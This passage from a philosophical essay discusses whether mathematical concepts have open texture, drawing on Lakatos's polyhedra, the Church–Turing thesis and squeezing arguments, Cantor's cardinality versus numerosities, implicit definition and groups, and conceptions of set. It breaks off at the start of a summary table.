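Several philosophers have objected that most mathematical concepts do not develop as "polyhedron" did, and De Benedetto (2023) summarizes their criticisms in *Lakatosian and Euclidean populations*. The logician Solomon Feferman pointed to natural number, a concept so clear that its history contains no series of competing definitions. He also thought that many later changes came from a wish to organize and generalize existing results rather than from refutations. Others complained that Lakatos paid too much attention to proofs. Mormann (2002), in *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics*, built on Lakatos but thought mathematical change came mainly from varying axioms.

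Feferman's example is slightly less clear-cut than it sounds, since Euclid's numbers began at 2 and many modern mathematicians begin theirs at 0. But he is right that no counterexample to a theorem forced these changes.

De Benedetto responds by treating Lakatos's account as one pattern among several. He compares episodes by how many versions of a concept people proposed, how far those versions competed to solve the same problem, and whether similar versions were about equally successful. For polyhedra, he finds thirteen versions in Lakatos's book, all attempts to deal with Euler's formula, and thinks similar ones were about equally successful. The count is generous, because it includes "convex polyhedra" and Lhuilier's list of exceptions, both of which restricted the theorem without changing the concept.

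His second example is Hamilton's search for quaternions. De Benedetto counts ten versions, which also competed to solve one problem, but here a tiny difference could decide between success and failure. Hamilton wanted to extend the complex numbers x + iy to triplets x + iy + jz, with i² = j² = −1, so that the length of a product would still be the product of the lengths. Squaring a triplet gives

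x² − y² − z² + 2ixy + 2jxz + (ij + ji)yz.

The square of a triplet has the right length without the last term. Hamilton tried ij = 0, but i and j each have length 1, so their product should too. He then adopted the rules ij = k and ji = −k, which cancel the term. To multiply any two triplets, he also had to treat k as a new unit and choose a value for k². If k² were 1, then (1 + k)(1 − k) would be 0, although each factor has length √2. If k² is −1, the product is 2, as it should be.

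De Benedetto's third example is the concept of a group before mathematicians defined it abstractly. He again counts thirteen versions, but they arose from three different problems. Number theorists classifying certain algebraic expressions arrived at finite groups in which the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter. Algebraists studying which equations have solutions by radicals arrived at groups of permutations, or rearrangements, of an equation's solutions. Geometers trying to order the different geometries arrived at groups of transformations. As with polyhedra, similar versions were about equally successful, but the main versions did not compete, so mathematicians could accept one without rejecting the others.

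De Benedetto acknowledges that his comparisons depend on how one reconstructs the history. He also ranks the definitions of polyhedron by their order of appearance in Lakatos's book, which assumes each improved on the one before. Even so, the examples are different enough to show that proofs and refutations are not the only way mathematical concepts change.

This is a serious objection to Lakatos if he meant to describe mathematics in general. It is less damaging to Shapiro, who needs only one mathematical concept with open texture to show that Waismann's exemption was too broad. His further suggestion, that open texture has historically been more the rule than the exception in mathematics, would need many more cases to support it. The comparison also suggests why "polyhedron" caused so much trouble. People had used the word for centuries before they defined it exactly, and the truth of a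 famous theorem depended on which solids it covered. Hamilton could discard one version after another because nobody had used "quaternion" in his sense before.

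## Two other histories: computability and sameness of size

People had calculated by rule and compared sizes for centuries before anyone defined computability or sameness of size exactly, so both are test cases for Shapiro's suggestion that open texture has been common in mathematics. Mathematicians agreed on a definition of computability within a few years of starting to look for one, and they still use it. The standard definition of sameness of size requires giving up Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part, and some mathematicians have since built theories that keep it.

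### Mechanical methods

In the early 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, mostly by following rules. Logicians called a method effective, or mechanical, if a person could carry it out by following rules in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it gives the result after finitely many steps, a human being could carry it out with only pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

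This was exact enough for recognizing a mechanical method when someone presented one, but not for proving that a problem has no mechanical method, because such a proof has to cover every method anyone could devise. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the main problem of mathematical logic as finding a mechanical method that decides whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that there is none, and each had to propose an exact definition of computability to do it.

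Church proposed to define the calculable functions as the recursive ones, which one can build from simple functions such as "add one" by a few fixed operations, including searching through the numbers in order for the first that meets some condition. He gave a second definition, λ-definability, based on repeated substitution in formulas, and proved with Stephen Kleene that the two define the same functions. Kurt Gödel considered Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The logician Emil Post complained that by calling it a definition Church had hidden a hypothesis in need of "continual verification". Both questioned whether the definition was adequate, since Church had given little reason to think that the recursive functions included everything a human computer could calculate. Nobody doubted that the recursive functions were an exact class.

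### Turing's analysis

Turing started from the human computer, a person calculating by hand. His machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and finitely many internal states. The current state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine does next. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square, and change its state. Suppose the tape represents a number as a row of strokes, so that 3 is three strokes. A machine can add one to any number by moving right past the strokes, printing another on the first blank square, and then stopping.

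He then argued that a machine of this kind can do whatever a human computer does. People write symbols on paper that we can think of as divided into squares. They can tell only finitely many symbols apart because, Turing reasoned, if there were infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little. They can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance and shift their gaze only a limited distance at a time. Their next step depends on what they see and on their state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Any complicated operation breaks down into steps that change at most one symbol. A machine that scans several squares at once can imitate all this, and an ordinary Turing machine can imitate that machine by replacing each large move with several small ones.

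The claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Turing's argument convinced Gödel, who said that before it logicians "had not perceived the sharp concept of mechanical procedures sharply." This fits his realism about concepts. But he later objected to one step of the argument, because he thought the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit.

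The definitions also agree. When Turing learned of Church's work, he quickly proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions. Post had independently described an imaginary worker who marks and erases boxes in a row, which is essentially Turing's machine. Every later attempt to make the informal notion exact has given the same class of functions.

Agreement alone is not conclusive, because several definitions can share a mistake. The philosopher of mathematics Georg Kreisel asked what excludes "the case of a systematic error". Logicians had also met a tempting class of functions that turned out to be too small. The primitive recursive functions, introduced in 1923, are roughly those that one can calculate with loops whose length is known before they start. In 1928 Ackermann found a function that a person can calculate by rule but that is not primitive recursive. In the version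 now usual,

A(0, n) = n + 1, A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1), A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)).

Turing's analysis makes this unlikely to happen again, because it gives a reason why no method a human could carry out would go further.

### Feasibility and missing values

In *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, Shapiro (2006) argued that the notion of computability was open in the early 1930s. Part of his evidence is that some mathematicians and logicians denied that certain recursive functions are computable, because nobody could ever work out their values. Anyone can follow the rules for Ackermann's function, for example, but A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits, and no computer made of the matter in the universe could write out A(5, 5). Shapiro concludes that it was not completely clear at the time whether feasibility should matter.

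His other evidence concerns partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. Halving is a partial function on the whole numbers, since 7 has no whole half. Partial functions became important because of a difficulty with listing the computable functions. Suppose a mechanical method listed all the computable functions that have a value for every input as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be computable too, but it would differ from each fₙ at n, so it would not be on the list. If the list also includes partial functions, the contradiction disappears, because g can be on the list as some fₖ that has no value at k. One can therefore list all the computable partial functions by listing the Turing machines, and much of the theory of computability depends on this.

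Logicians call a partial function computable if some algorithm outputs its value whenever there is one and outputs nothing otherwise, typically by running for ever. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argued in 2013 that this definition is wrong and that the algorithm must also indicate when there is no value, either by printing a special symbol or by stopping without an answer.

The two definitions agree about halving but not about the function that gives, for any program, the number of steps it takes to stop. One can compute this function in the usual sense by running the program and counting. Oliver and Smiley's definition also requires the algorithm to report when a program will never stop, and Turing's work implies that no algorithm can do this for every program. Shapiro thinks that nothing mathematicians had said or done in the 1930s decided between the two definitions, and that logicians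 kept the usual one because it proved fruitful.

This second example seems stronger. Someone could answer the first by saying that "computable" had an everyday sense, in which feasibility matters, and a technical sense, in which it never did. Partial functions raised a question that people using the technical sense had not considered, as when mathematicians first asked which of the numbers m + n√−5 are prime. But the example shows less than it might seem to, because the two definitions agree about every function that has a value for every input, and Church's thesis was originally about those functions.

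### Squeezing arguments

Kreisel found a way to argue that an informal notion has exactly the same extension as a formal one. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces it to a 1967 paper of his. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the general form. The first premise is that everything that meets some exact condition S falls under the informal notion, and the second is that everything that falls under the informal notion meets some exact condition N. The third is a theorem that everything that meets N also meets S. It follows that the informal notion has the same extension as S and N.

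The first two premises are easy to satisfy. As Smith notes, any man over seven feet is tall and any tall man is over five feet. But many men are between five and seven feet, so the third premise is false and the argument fails.

Kreisel applied the method to logical validity. An argument is valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. The sufficient condition is that the argument has a proof in a standard system of first-order logic, since every rule of the system plainly preserves truth. The necessary condition is that no interpretation in the natural numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, "all F are G, some G are H, so some F are H" fails if F means "multiple of 4", G "even" and H "prime". Every multiple of 4 is even and the even number 2 is prime, but no multiple of 4 is prime. The third premise is the theorem that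 any argument with no such counterexample has a proof.

In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith makes the same kind of argument for functions with a value for every input. His sufficient condition is that the function is recursive, because a person with enough time and paper could work through a program for any recursive function. For the necessary condition, he uses a very permissive account of algorithms from Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii. Turing's account would not work, because he assumed a tape of fixed shape, whereas people add and throw away sheets as they work.

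An algorithm in Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's sense works on a network of cells. Each cell contains one of finitely many symbols and has a limited number of links to others. At each step the algorithm can replace one patch of the network, including the links inside it, and then move to a nearby patch. Each algorithm has finitely many instructions and a fixed limit on the size of its patches and moves, but that limit can be as large as one likes. Smith allows patches the size of a galaxy. The condition therefore admits many procedures that nobody would call simple, which is acceptable because a necessary condition only has to cover every genuine case.

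To prove the third premise, one gives each state of the network a code number. Because each step makes only a limited change, a primitive recursive function gives the code of the state at any step of the calculation. Searching for the first step at which the algorithm has stopped and reading off the answer is then a recursive operation, so these algorithms compute only recursive functions.

### What a squeezing argument assumes

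Only the third premise is purely mathematical. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a mailing-list post, objects that any conclusion about the informal concept requires affirming some connection between it and the exact conditions, and that this step is not mathematics. Smith had pointed out in 2010 that mathematicians already accept such connections in proofs. Textbooks, for example, state as a theorem that some computable functions are not primitive recursive, although "computable" there is the informal notion. He seems right about this practice, but if someone rejected his second premise, Smith would have to discuss what computing is, and calculation would not help him.

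Some logicians have replaced the premises with axioms about computing and derived the thesis from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that such a proof convinces only people who accept that the axioms correctly describe effective calculation, which is another thesis of the same sort.

Even if Turing's definition has the right extension, it may not explain what computability is. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but thinks that analyses based on Turing's work are circular. Turing machines work on symbols, so we can say which function of numbers a machine computes only once we have correlated symbols with numbers. A contrived notation could mark the number of every program that stops with a special sign, and a machine could then "compute" an uncomputable function by reading the sign. The obvious way to exclude such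 notations is to require that people can compute which numeral stands for which number, but this requirement uses the concept being analysed.

The squeezing argument also cannot close an open notion. Suppose established use left it undecided whether some function is computable but made both informal premises true. If the function meets the sufficient condition, it is computable by the first premise. If it does not, then by the theorem it also fails the necessary condition, so by the second premise it is not computable. Either way, established use had already decided the question, contrary to the supposition. So if a notion is open, established use does not make both premises true, and anyone who accepts both has partly decided how to use the word.

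Everyone would accept, for example, that a convex solid with plane faces is a polyhedron and that a polyhedron must have plane faces. The picture frame has plane faces but is not convex, so no theorem can show that the two conditions coincide.

Smith accepts this limit. He thinks a squeezing argument has no prospects for the everyday idea of computability, which leaves unclear who or what is computing and whether feasibility matters. Someone who requires feasibility will reject the first premise, because Ackermann's function is not feasible to compute, and someone who counts hypothetical machines that complete infinitely many steps may reject the second. The argument applies to a notion that people have already sharpened informally to mean step-by-step work on symbols by an agent with fixed limits but unlimited time and paper. Smith argues that this sharpening, though it leaves the notion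 vague, is enough to fix its extension. He says the same of validity, since before any sharpening it is unclear whether "the cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules" is valid.

### The natural numbers and the even numbers

Sameness of size caused difficulty because people had two ways of judging it. A part is smaller than the whole, so removing an egg from a full box leaves fewer eggs. If every egg has its own cup and no cups are left over, there are as many cups as eggs. The two principles never conflict for finite collections.

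For infinite collections, the two ways of comparing size conflict. The even numbers are only part of the natural numbers, so there should be fewer of them. But matching each natural number n with 2n leaves no number on either side unmatched, so there should be equally many. Shapiro distinguishes this conflict, in which earlier use gives two contradictory answers, from open texture, in which earlier use gives no answer about a new case.

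Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, shows that mathematicians responded to this problem in several ways. In the ninth century Thabit ibn Qurra held that the even numbers are half of all numbers and the multiples of three are a third, because one number in every three is a multiple of three. In 1638 Galileo used the example of the square numbers and concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. In the nineteenth century Bernard Bolzano knew that one can match an infinite collection with part of itself, but denied that this makes the two equal in size.

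Georg Cantor defined two sets as having the same cardinal number if their members can be matched one to one. He kept the other principle only in a weaker form, that a part is never larger than the whole. Under his definition, the even numbers, the squares and the fractions are each as numerous as the natural numbers. Infinite sets can still differ in size. Cantor had proved in 1874 that the natural numbers cannot be matched one to one with the real numbers, so there are more real numbers. Most mathematicians adopted his definition, which led to a theory with surprising theorems.

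Cantor did not think the older intuition was simply a mistake. He wrote that the set of natural numbers has "more reality" than the set of even numbers, although their cardinal numbers are equal. Mancosu remarks that Cantor did not consider whether one could also measure this difference in reality.

### Sizes that keep the part-whole principle

The density of a set of numbers is the limit, as n grows, of the proportion of numbers up to n that belong to the set. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of three 1/3, as ibn Qurra would have wished. But density violates the part-whole principle, because adding the number 1 to the even numbers leaves their density unchanged, and every finite set has density 0.

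In his 1981 dissertation, Fred Katz worked out a consistent theory that keeps the principle. Vieri Benci, Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti later developed another, the theory of numerosities. The basic idea is to count a set in stages, where stage n gives the number of its members from 0 to n.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
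| All natural numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If a set leaves out some number k, its count is behind the count of all natural numbers from stage k onwards. So if we ignore finitely many stages at the beginning, every part is smaller than the whole. But the even numbers are ahead of the odd numbers at every even stage and level with them at every odd stage, so comparing them requires choosing which stages matter. An ultrafilter makes all such choices at once. It is a collection of sets of stages that count as decisive, chosen consistently so that, for any set of stages, either that set or the set of remaining stages is decisive, but not both. The theory also requires that no finite set of stages be decisive.

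If the even stages are decisive, there is one more even number than odd numbers, and the total number of natural numbers is odd. If the odd stages are decisive, there are equally many of each and the total is even. Leaving 0 out of the even numbers changes the comparison again. Mancosu concedes that one could accuse the theory of drawing too many distinctions. The theory also needs a special type of ultrafilter, and the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that one exists.

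In return, infinite sizes obey the familiar rules of arithmetic. Adding one member always makes a set larger, whereas in Cantor's theory it doesn't change the size of an infinite set. In *Galileo's paradox and numerosities*, Błaszczyk uses a simplified version to calculate that if the natural numbers have size α, the squares have size √α rounded down to a whole number. This matches the finite pattern, since there are 10 squares from 1 to 100.

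### Why only one definition has a rival

Gödel claimed that both histories could have ended in only one way. He said that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could "decide for a different concept", and that there was "hardly any choice left but to accept" Cantor's definition of equality between numbers. He defended Cantor's definition by arguing that the number of things in a collection should not change if one alters their properties or relations. If one can pair off the things in two collections, one could in principle alter each thing in the first until it was exactly like its partner in the second. The collections would then be indistinguishable, so they must have had the same number all along.

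Mancosu replies that this assumes what Gödel wanted to prove. In the theory of numerosities, rearranging an infinite collection can change its size, because it changes how many members appear at each stage. For example, renaming 0, 2, 4 and so on as 0, 1, 2 and so on roughly doubles the number of members that appear by a late stage. Rearranging a finite collection never changes its size, so experience with finite collections doesn't settle whether Gödel's premise holds for infinite ones.

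No comparable rival has appeared for Turing's definition, at least for functions that always have a value. One reason is that nobody had to give up a principle about computing to accept it. Every function that people had computed remained computable. Computer scientists now study feasibility separately, in complexity theory, so those who cared about it did not lose their subject. Agreement about "computable" is therefore partly agreement to discuss some questions under other names.

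Any consistent definition of sameness of size must violate one of the two old principles, even for sets as familiar as the natural numbers and the even numbers. Trying to construct a squeezing argument shows the difference from computability. Both sides accept that two sets of natural numbers have the same size only if their members can be matched one to one, and that a set has the same size as itself. The natural numbers and the even numbers can be matched but are not the same set, so this disputed case lies between the two conditions, as the picture frame did.

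Shapiro considers the theories that keep the part-whole principle much less elegant than Cantor's and dependent on rather ad hoc choices. Cantor's definition needs no ultrafilter, and it gives the same answer however one arranges the members of a set. These are good reasons to use it as the standard definition, but they do not show that Bolzano misunderstood "the same size". The principle he relied on had as much support in earlier use as the one Cantor kept.

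## What a formal definition closes and what it leaves open

Cantor defined sameness of size in terms of sets and one-to-one matching, so his definition is only as exact as those notions. Every definition explains a word using other words, and the chain has to end at primitive terms, which the theory leaves undefined. A formal definition decides every case only if something fixes the meaning of these terms too.

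### Frege and Hilbert

In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), David Hilbert used axioms to fix the meaning of the basic terms that occur in them, a method called implicit definition. Euclid had described a point as "that which has no part", but Hilbert gave no such description. He assumed three kinds of things, called them points, lines and planes, and stated axioms about them, for example that exactly one line passes through any two points. Anything that satisfies all the axioms can serve as the points, lines and planes.

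Frege objected in letters to Hilbert that an axiom is a truth about things already identified, so it cannot also determine what those things are. Zayton reports that, in Frege's view, one can only elucidate the basic terms or explain them informally. Hilbert replied that a theory is only a framework of concepts and their relations, and that the points could be love, law, chimney sweeps or anything else, as long as the axioms came out true. Frege then complained that Hilbert's axioms did not let him decide whether his pocket watch was a point.

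Frege was right that Hilbert's axioms do not determine whether a watch is a point, but Hilbert meant them to settle whether a whole system of things, some taken as points and others as lines, satisfies certain conditions. Frege conceded something similar when he said that such axioms could at most define a higher-level concept. Implicit definition is therefore better suited to concepts that apply to whole systems.

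### Groups and symmetry

The concept of a group is of this kind. A group is a collection with an operation that combines any two members x and y into a member xy and satisfies three axioms:

- (xy)z = x(yz) for all members x, y and z.
- There is a member e, called the unit, with ex = xe = x for every x.
- Every x has an inverse, a member y with xy = yx = e.

Turns through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees bring a square back onto itself, and they form a group if xy means doing one turn and then the other. The unit is the turn through 0 degrees, and the inverse of the 90-degree turn is the 270-degree turn. The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the unit. They do not form a group under subtraction, because (5 − 3) − 1 is 1 and 5 − (3 − 1) is 3. They also do not form a group under multiplication, because no integer multiplied by 2 gives 1.

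These answers follow from the axioms, and anyone who disputed them would have misunderstood the definition. "Unit" is more like "point". Whether 0 is a unit has no answer until someone specifies the operation, since 0 is the unit for addition but not for multiplication.

Mathematicians use groups to study symmetry. A symmetry of a figure is a movement that leaves it looking the same. Doing two such movements in succession gives another, and each has a movement that reverses it, so the symmetries of any figure form a group. This is a good argument that the definition of a group is adequate, but the definition does not cover everything people call symmetry. People call faces symmetrical although the two halves never match exactly, and the only symmetry such a face has in the mathematical sense is leaving it in place.

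The pattern on a floor of square tiles repeats from tile to tile, but sliding the whole floor along by one tile moves its edges. An oblong floor therefore has only four symmetries: no movement, a half turn and two reflections. Mathematicians who want to describe the repetition inside the floor use a different structure, a groupoid, in which only some pairs of members combine. The group axioms don't determine whether the repetition is "really" symmetry, and a mathematician could decide that it is without correcting any theorem about groups.

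### Why proof seems to need closed concepts

Shapiro and Roberts argue that rigorously defined concepts have no open texture. As Zayton reconstructs their idea, the axioms close the primitive terms by implicitly defining them, and every term defined from closed terms is closed too. They also think proof needs closed concepts. Mathematicians use a proved result in later proofs without going back to its own proof. If the result's terms had open texture, an unforeseen case might undermine it, and mathematicians would have to "constantly check every lemma used in every proof".

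Euler's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose every face of a polyhedron has n sides and m faces meet at every corner. Each edge belongs to two faces and has two ends, so nF = 2E and mV = 2E. Substituting these in V − E + F = 2 and dividing by 2E gives

1/m + 1/n = 1/2 + 1/E.

The left side must therefore be greater than 1/2. With m and n at least 3, only five pairs satisfy this: (3, 3), (3, 4), (4, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 3). They correspond to Euclid's five regular solids. Someone who uses Euler's formula as a lemma here has no reason to look at Cauchy's proof of it. But if Kepler's small stellated dodecahedron is a polyhedron, the lemma is false. The solid's faces have five sides and meet five at a corner, and 1/5 + 1/5 is less than 1/2. Accepting it as a polyhedron would therefore upset the theorem that there are only five regular solids.

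This argument shows why mathematicians want closed concepts, but it doesn't show that they have them. Their practice provides some evidence that they do, since new cases rarely force them to revise a concept today. Zayton notes that they worry more about proofs so long or specialized that hardly anyone can check them, such as the classification of the finite simple groups by a large collaboration.

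Zayton also doubts that proof has to provide certainty. He draws on Silvia De Toffoli, who argues that fallible people can be justified in believing a theorem if they have an argument that experts have checked and accepted, even if the argument later turns out to contain a gap. He also cites Kenny Easwaran's observation that published proofs are usually detailed enough that a counterexample to the theorem can lead mathematicians to the faulty step. Lakatos's method of lemma-incorporation depends on this. Someone who accepted the star-faced solid could trace the trouble in the classification to Euler's formula, and from there to Cauchy's first step. So open texture would make proofs less dependable to build on, but mathematicians would have a way to repair them.

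Frenzel (2024), in *The Problem of Open Texture in Mathematics*, gives another reason to think formal definitions are closed. They are stipulations and do not try to capture an earlier notion, so an intuitively appealing counterexample does not count against them. Frenzel calls such a definition final and unrevisable. The drawback is that it is no longer entirely clear what kind of objects a proof that uses it is about.

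Calling a formal definition "final" seems too strong if it means that nobody will have a reason to change it. Hardy's textbook definition of "prime" was a stipulation, and a later edition replaced it. No counterexample can refute a stipulation, but people usually stipulate a definition because they hope it will be useful, and it may turn out not to be.

### What the group axioms rely on

Vecht, in *Open texture clarified*, argues that algebraically defined mathematical concepts are the only ones without open texture. "Group" is the standard example, because a thing is a group exactly when it satisfies the axioms. Zayton objects that the argument assumes people can settle once and for all what sort of thing could satisfy the axioms.

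The word "collection" in the definition above shows the difficulty. In textbooks it means a set. John Conway's surreal numbers, which include the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones, satisfy the group axioms under addition. But under the usual axioms of set theory there are too many of them to form a set, so strictly they are not a group. Conway marked this difference with a capital letter, calling them a "Field" rather than a "field" (a group with a suitable multiplication). Zayton gives other examples, such as the group-like objects of category theory, which need not be sets.

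He concludes that defining "group" by its models moves the open texture to the concept of a set. One can specify a theory of sets, usually the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms with the axiom of choice (ZFC), but defining by models does not work for ZFC itself, because its models would have to be sets too. This difficulty is real, but it has little bearing on most groups. The rotations of a square form a group on every seriously proposed view of sets, and the undecided cases involve enormous collections or unusual foundations.

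Implicit definition can be explained without models, by saying that the meaning of "unit" consists in the inferences people may make to and from sentences containing it. This avoids sets but makes the meaning depend on the logic and on the theory's vocabulary. Zayton's example is the natural numbers. People use them to count all kinds of things, and they apply induction to statements in any vocabulary. For example, they infer that every domino falls if the first one falls and each knocks over the next, though no theory of pure arithmetic contains the word "domino".

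The restriction also matters within mathematics. Suppose one adds to Peano's first-order axioms a symbol T for "is the code of a true statement of arithmetic", with suitable axioms for it. If induction also covers formulas containing T, one can prove Gödel's statement G, which cannot be proved from the original axioms. Most mathematicians would extend induction to T without hesitation, which suggests that their concept of number was never tied to the original list of symbols. Zayton worries that rigour may close concepts "only at the cost of hobbling them".

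This is close to Strawson's complaint about changing the subject, and Zayton considers two replies. The first is that replacing concepts is how mathematics works, since mathematicians choose axioms for mathematical reasons and deduce what follows. The second is that a concept may be a patchwork, so that a formal theory describes one patch and some of its results carry over to others. Zayton does not claim that either reply succeeds. The first seems right about pure mathematics but doesn't help someone who wanted to know about the original concept. With the second, someone would still have to check in each case that the results carry over.

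Tanswell questions whether mathematicians use the closed concepts at all. He borrows the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people take themselves to be using, and an operative one, which fits what they do. For example, a school's rules may define a late pupil as one who arrives after 8:30, while the teachers mark as late only those who miss the register. Mathematicians profess to work in set theory, but it plays almost no part in some fields, including the study of knots and other low-dimensional shapes, where even published proofs rely on pictures. It is also not always clear from the textbooks which theory mathematicians profess to use. Zayton cites Colin McLarty's finding that the sets in well-known topology textbooks could be those of ZFC or of a quite different theory based on functions.

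Zayton finds this convincing as an account of practice but thinks it doesn't address whether rigour could close the concepts if mathematicians applied it consistently. Both points seem right. A set-theoretic definition of a knot may decide every case, but a knot theorist who meets an odd case may consult the pictures first and correct the definition if the two conflict.

### The concept of a set

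Frege assumed, roughly, that for every property there is a collection of exactly the things that have it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked him about the property of being a collection that is not a member of itself. The collection of all such collections would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, which is a contradiction. *The concept of a set* (2009) argues that the mathematical concept of a set is therefore not obvious, although philosophers who notice this usually conclude only that it needs a more sophisticated interpretation.

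Shapiro asks whether "collection" once had open texture, and describes three possibilities. One is that there was always a single, fully determinate notion, which mathematicians only had to describe correctly. The logician George Boolos seems to have believed this, since he thought that "set" and "collection" meant the same and that ZFC was about all collections. Gödel held a similar view of the iterative notion of set, which is the one mathematicians use. On this notion, sets are formed in steps, first all sets of some given objects, then all sets of what is now available, and so on without end. Starting from nothing, the first step gives only the empty set, and the next four bring the total to 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 sets. A set's members are always available before the set itself, so no set contains itself and no step produces a set of all sets.

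Shapiro considers a collection of his favourite things, which includes the number 17 and his old running shoes. He grows fond of the collection and adds it to itself. This alone produces no contradiction, and people would understand what he meant. The collection is not an iterative set, but earlier use of "collection" doesn't seem to rule it out.

The second possibility is that "collection" covers several notions, each fully determinate. Shapiro discusses Luca Incurvati's 2021 book *Conceptions of Set and the Foundations of Mathematics*, which starts from an intuitive, open-textured concept of set and compares five ways of making it more definite. These differ on the cases that caused trouble.

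| Conception | What forms a set | Can a set contain itself? | Is there a set of all sets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Things available at an earlier step | No | No |
| Limitation of size | Any things, unless there are too many | Not excluded | No |
| Naive | The things that share any property, in a logic that tolerates contradictions | Yes | Yes |
| Stratified | The things that meet a condition in which each set can have a level one above its members | Yes | Yes |
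| Graph | Anything one can draw as dots joined by arrows, loops included | Yes | No |

The stratified conception, which comes from W. V. O. Quine, avoids Russell's paradox because the condition "x is not a member of x" would require x to be on two levels at once. Incurvati considers the iterative conception the best overall, and Shapiro asks what it is best for.

His third possibility is that no determinate notions underlie the word. People can sharpen it in incompatible ways, and the results may still have open texture. Shapiro only tentatively suggests that "collection" is like this, but a dispute about the iterative conception supports him. Each step is supposed to form all sets of the available objects. Cantor asked whether any set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent,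 neither proves nor refutes that such a set exists.

An unprovable statement is not in itself a sign of open texture. G is unprovable, but people agree about which structure the natural numbers are. Set theorists, however, disagree about whether there is one universe of sets, as John Steel believes, or many, as Joel Hamkins believes. If Hamkins is right, even the iterative conception does not determine a single universe. Tanswell proposes treating the dispute as a question about which concept of set to adopt.

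If people have to choose, they need to know what the theory is for. Michael Dummett complained that warning someone of the contradiction is only "to wield the big stick", since it does not explain why some collections cannot have a number. Shapiro thinks the warning is enough if set theory is a mathematical theory like any other. Geometers accept both Euclidean and curved geometries, and by Hilbert's standard a theory needs only to be consistent. But set theory also has a special purpose, which is to provide one setting where mathematicians can represent and compare all their objects. For that purpose it should have one official version, with axioms justified by how well they serve that purpose.

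Shapiro explains why there is no set of all sets by noting that, whatever domain mathematicians accept, they can go on to consider all sets of its members, so no fixed domain can contain all present and future mathematics. This explanation does not depend on what "collection" meant. If it is correct, the concept of set remains open to new cases by design.

### Stretching "all" and "or"

The students in Lakatos's dialogue eventually ask whether stretching has any limit. One observes that every statement has an interpretation narrow enough to make it true and another wide enough to make it false. If people may stretch any word as far as they like, they can refute any statement. The students therefore distinguish descriptive terms, such as "polyhedron" and "face", from logical ones, such as "all", "not" and "or". If only the descriptive terms may stretch, some statements stay true however far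 those terms stretch. For example, "If all polyhedra are simple and all simple things satisfy the formula, then all polyhedra satisfy the formula" is true whatever one counts as a polyhedron.

Logical words can be unclear too. In the dialogue, the students' dispute about the cylinder's missing diagonals was really about whether "every" requires at least one instance. In other arguments, the change in meaning is more drastic. "All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" together imply that Tweety flies, but not if "all" means "nearly all".

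Lakatos was sceptical that rigour could end such disputes. In a note to the third of his articles, he wrote that each increase in rigour brings criticism closer to the foundations, until it reaches a layer that people find too familiar to criticize. He thought standards of rigour differ only in where they place that layer. One student in his dialogue fears a "vicious infinity" of ever longer theorems.

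John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who edited the book after Lakatos's death, disagreed with part of this in their notes. Currie reports and accepts their remark that stretching descriptive terms does not affect whether a proof is valid. In another note they reject a student's suggestion that the proof must always remain doubtful. Once people have specified the logical terms, first-order logic provides an exact test of validity, and a careful enough analysis moves all the doubt from the proof to the axioms. The editors were confident that Lakatos would have corrected the passage himself.

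Their reply assumes that the logical terms have fixed meanings, but some mathematicians reject the usual ones. A well-known proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let a be √2 raised to the power √2. If a is rational, it is an example. If a is irrational, then a raised to the power √2 is 2, which is an example. Intuitionists reject the assumption that a is either rational or irrational, because they accept "A or B" only when there is a method for finding out which is true. Baskent (2025), in *"Proofs and Refutations", non-classically and game theoretically*, reads Lakatos's dialogue as an example of paraconsistent reasoning, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

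This does not refute the editors, because a formal proof states which rules it uses. The proof about powers is valid under the classical rules but not under the intuitionist ones. Someone who changes the meaning of "or" is using a different system and has not found a mistake in the first. The editors' point therefore shows that the proof is valid under its stated rules, but not that the classical "or" is the right one.

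### The two questions applied

Moving the doubt onto the axioms raises the question of what could count against consistent axioms. Currie discusses Lakatos's later answer, that a formal theory should faithfully translate some informal mathematics and that an informal theorem can count against it. For example, if Peano's axioms are consistent, people can add the false claim that a program searching for a proof of 1 = 2 from those axioms eventually stops, and no contradiction follows. They reject the new theory because for every particular step one can prove that the program does not stop there, and they know what "eventually" means. Lakatos admitted that in such a conflict the informal theory may be the one at fault, as it was with Frege's collections.

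The opening section separated two questions, whether a definition settles every case and whether it is adequate.

| Position | Does the definition settle every case? | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|---|
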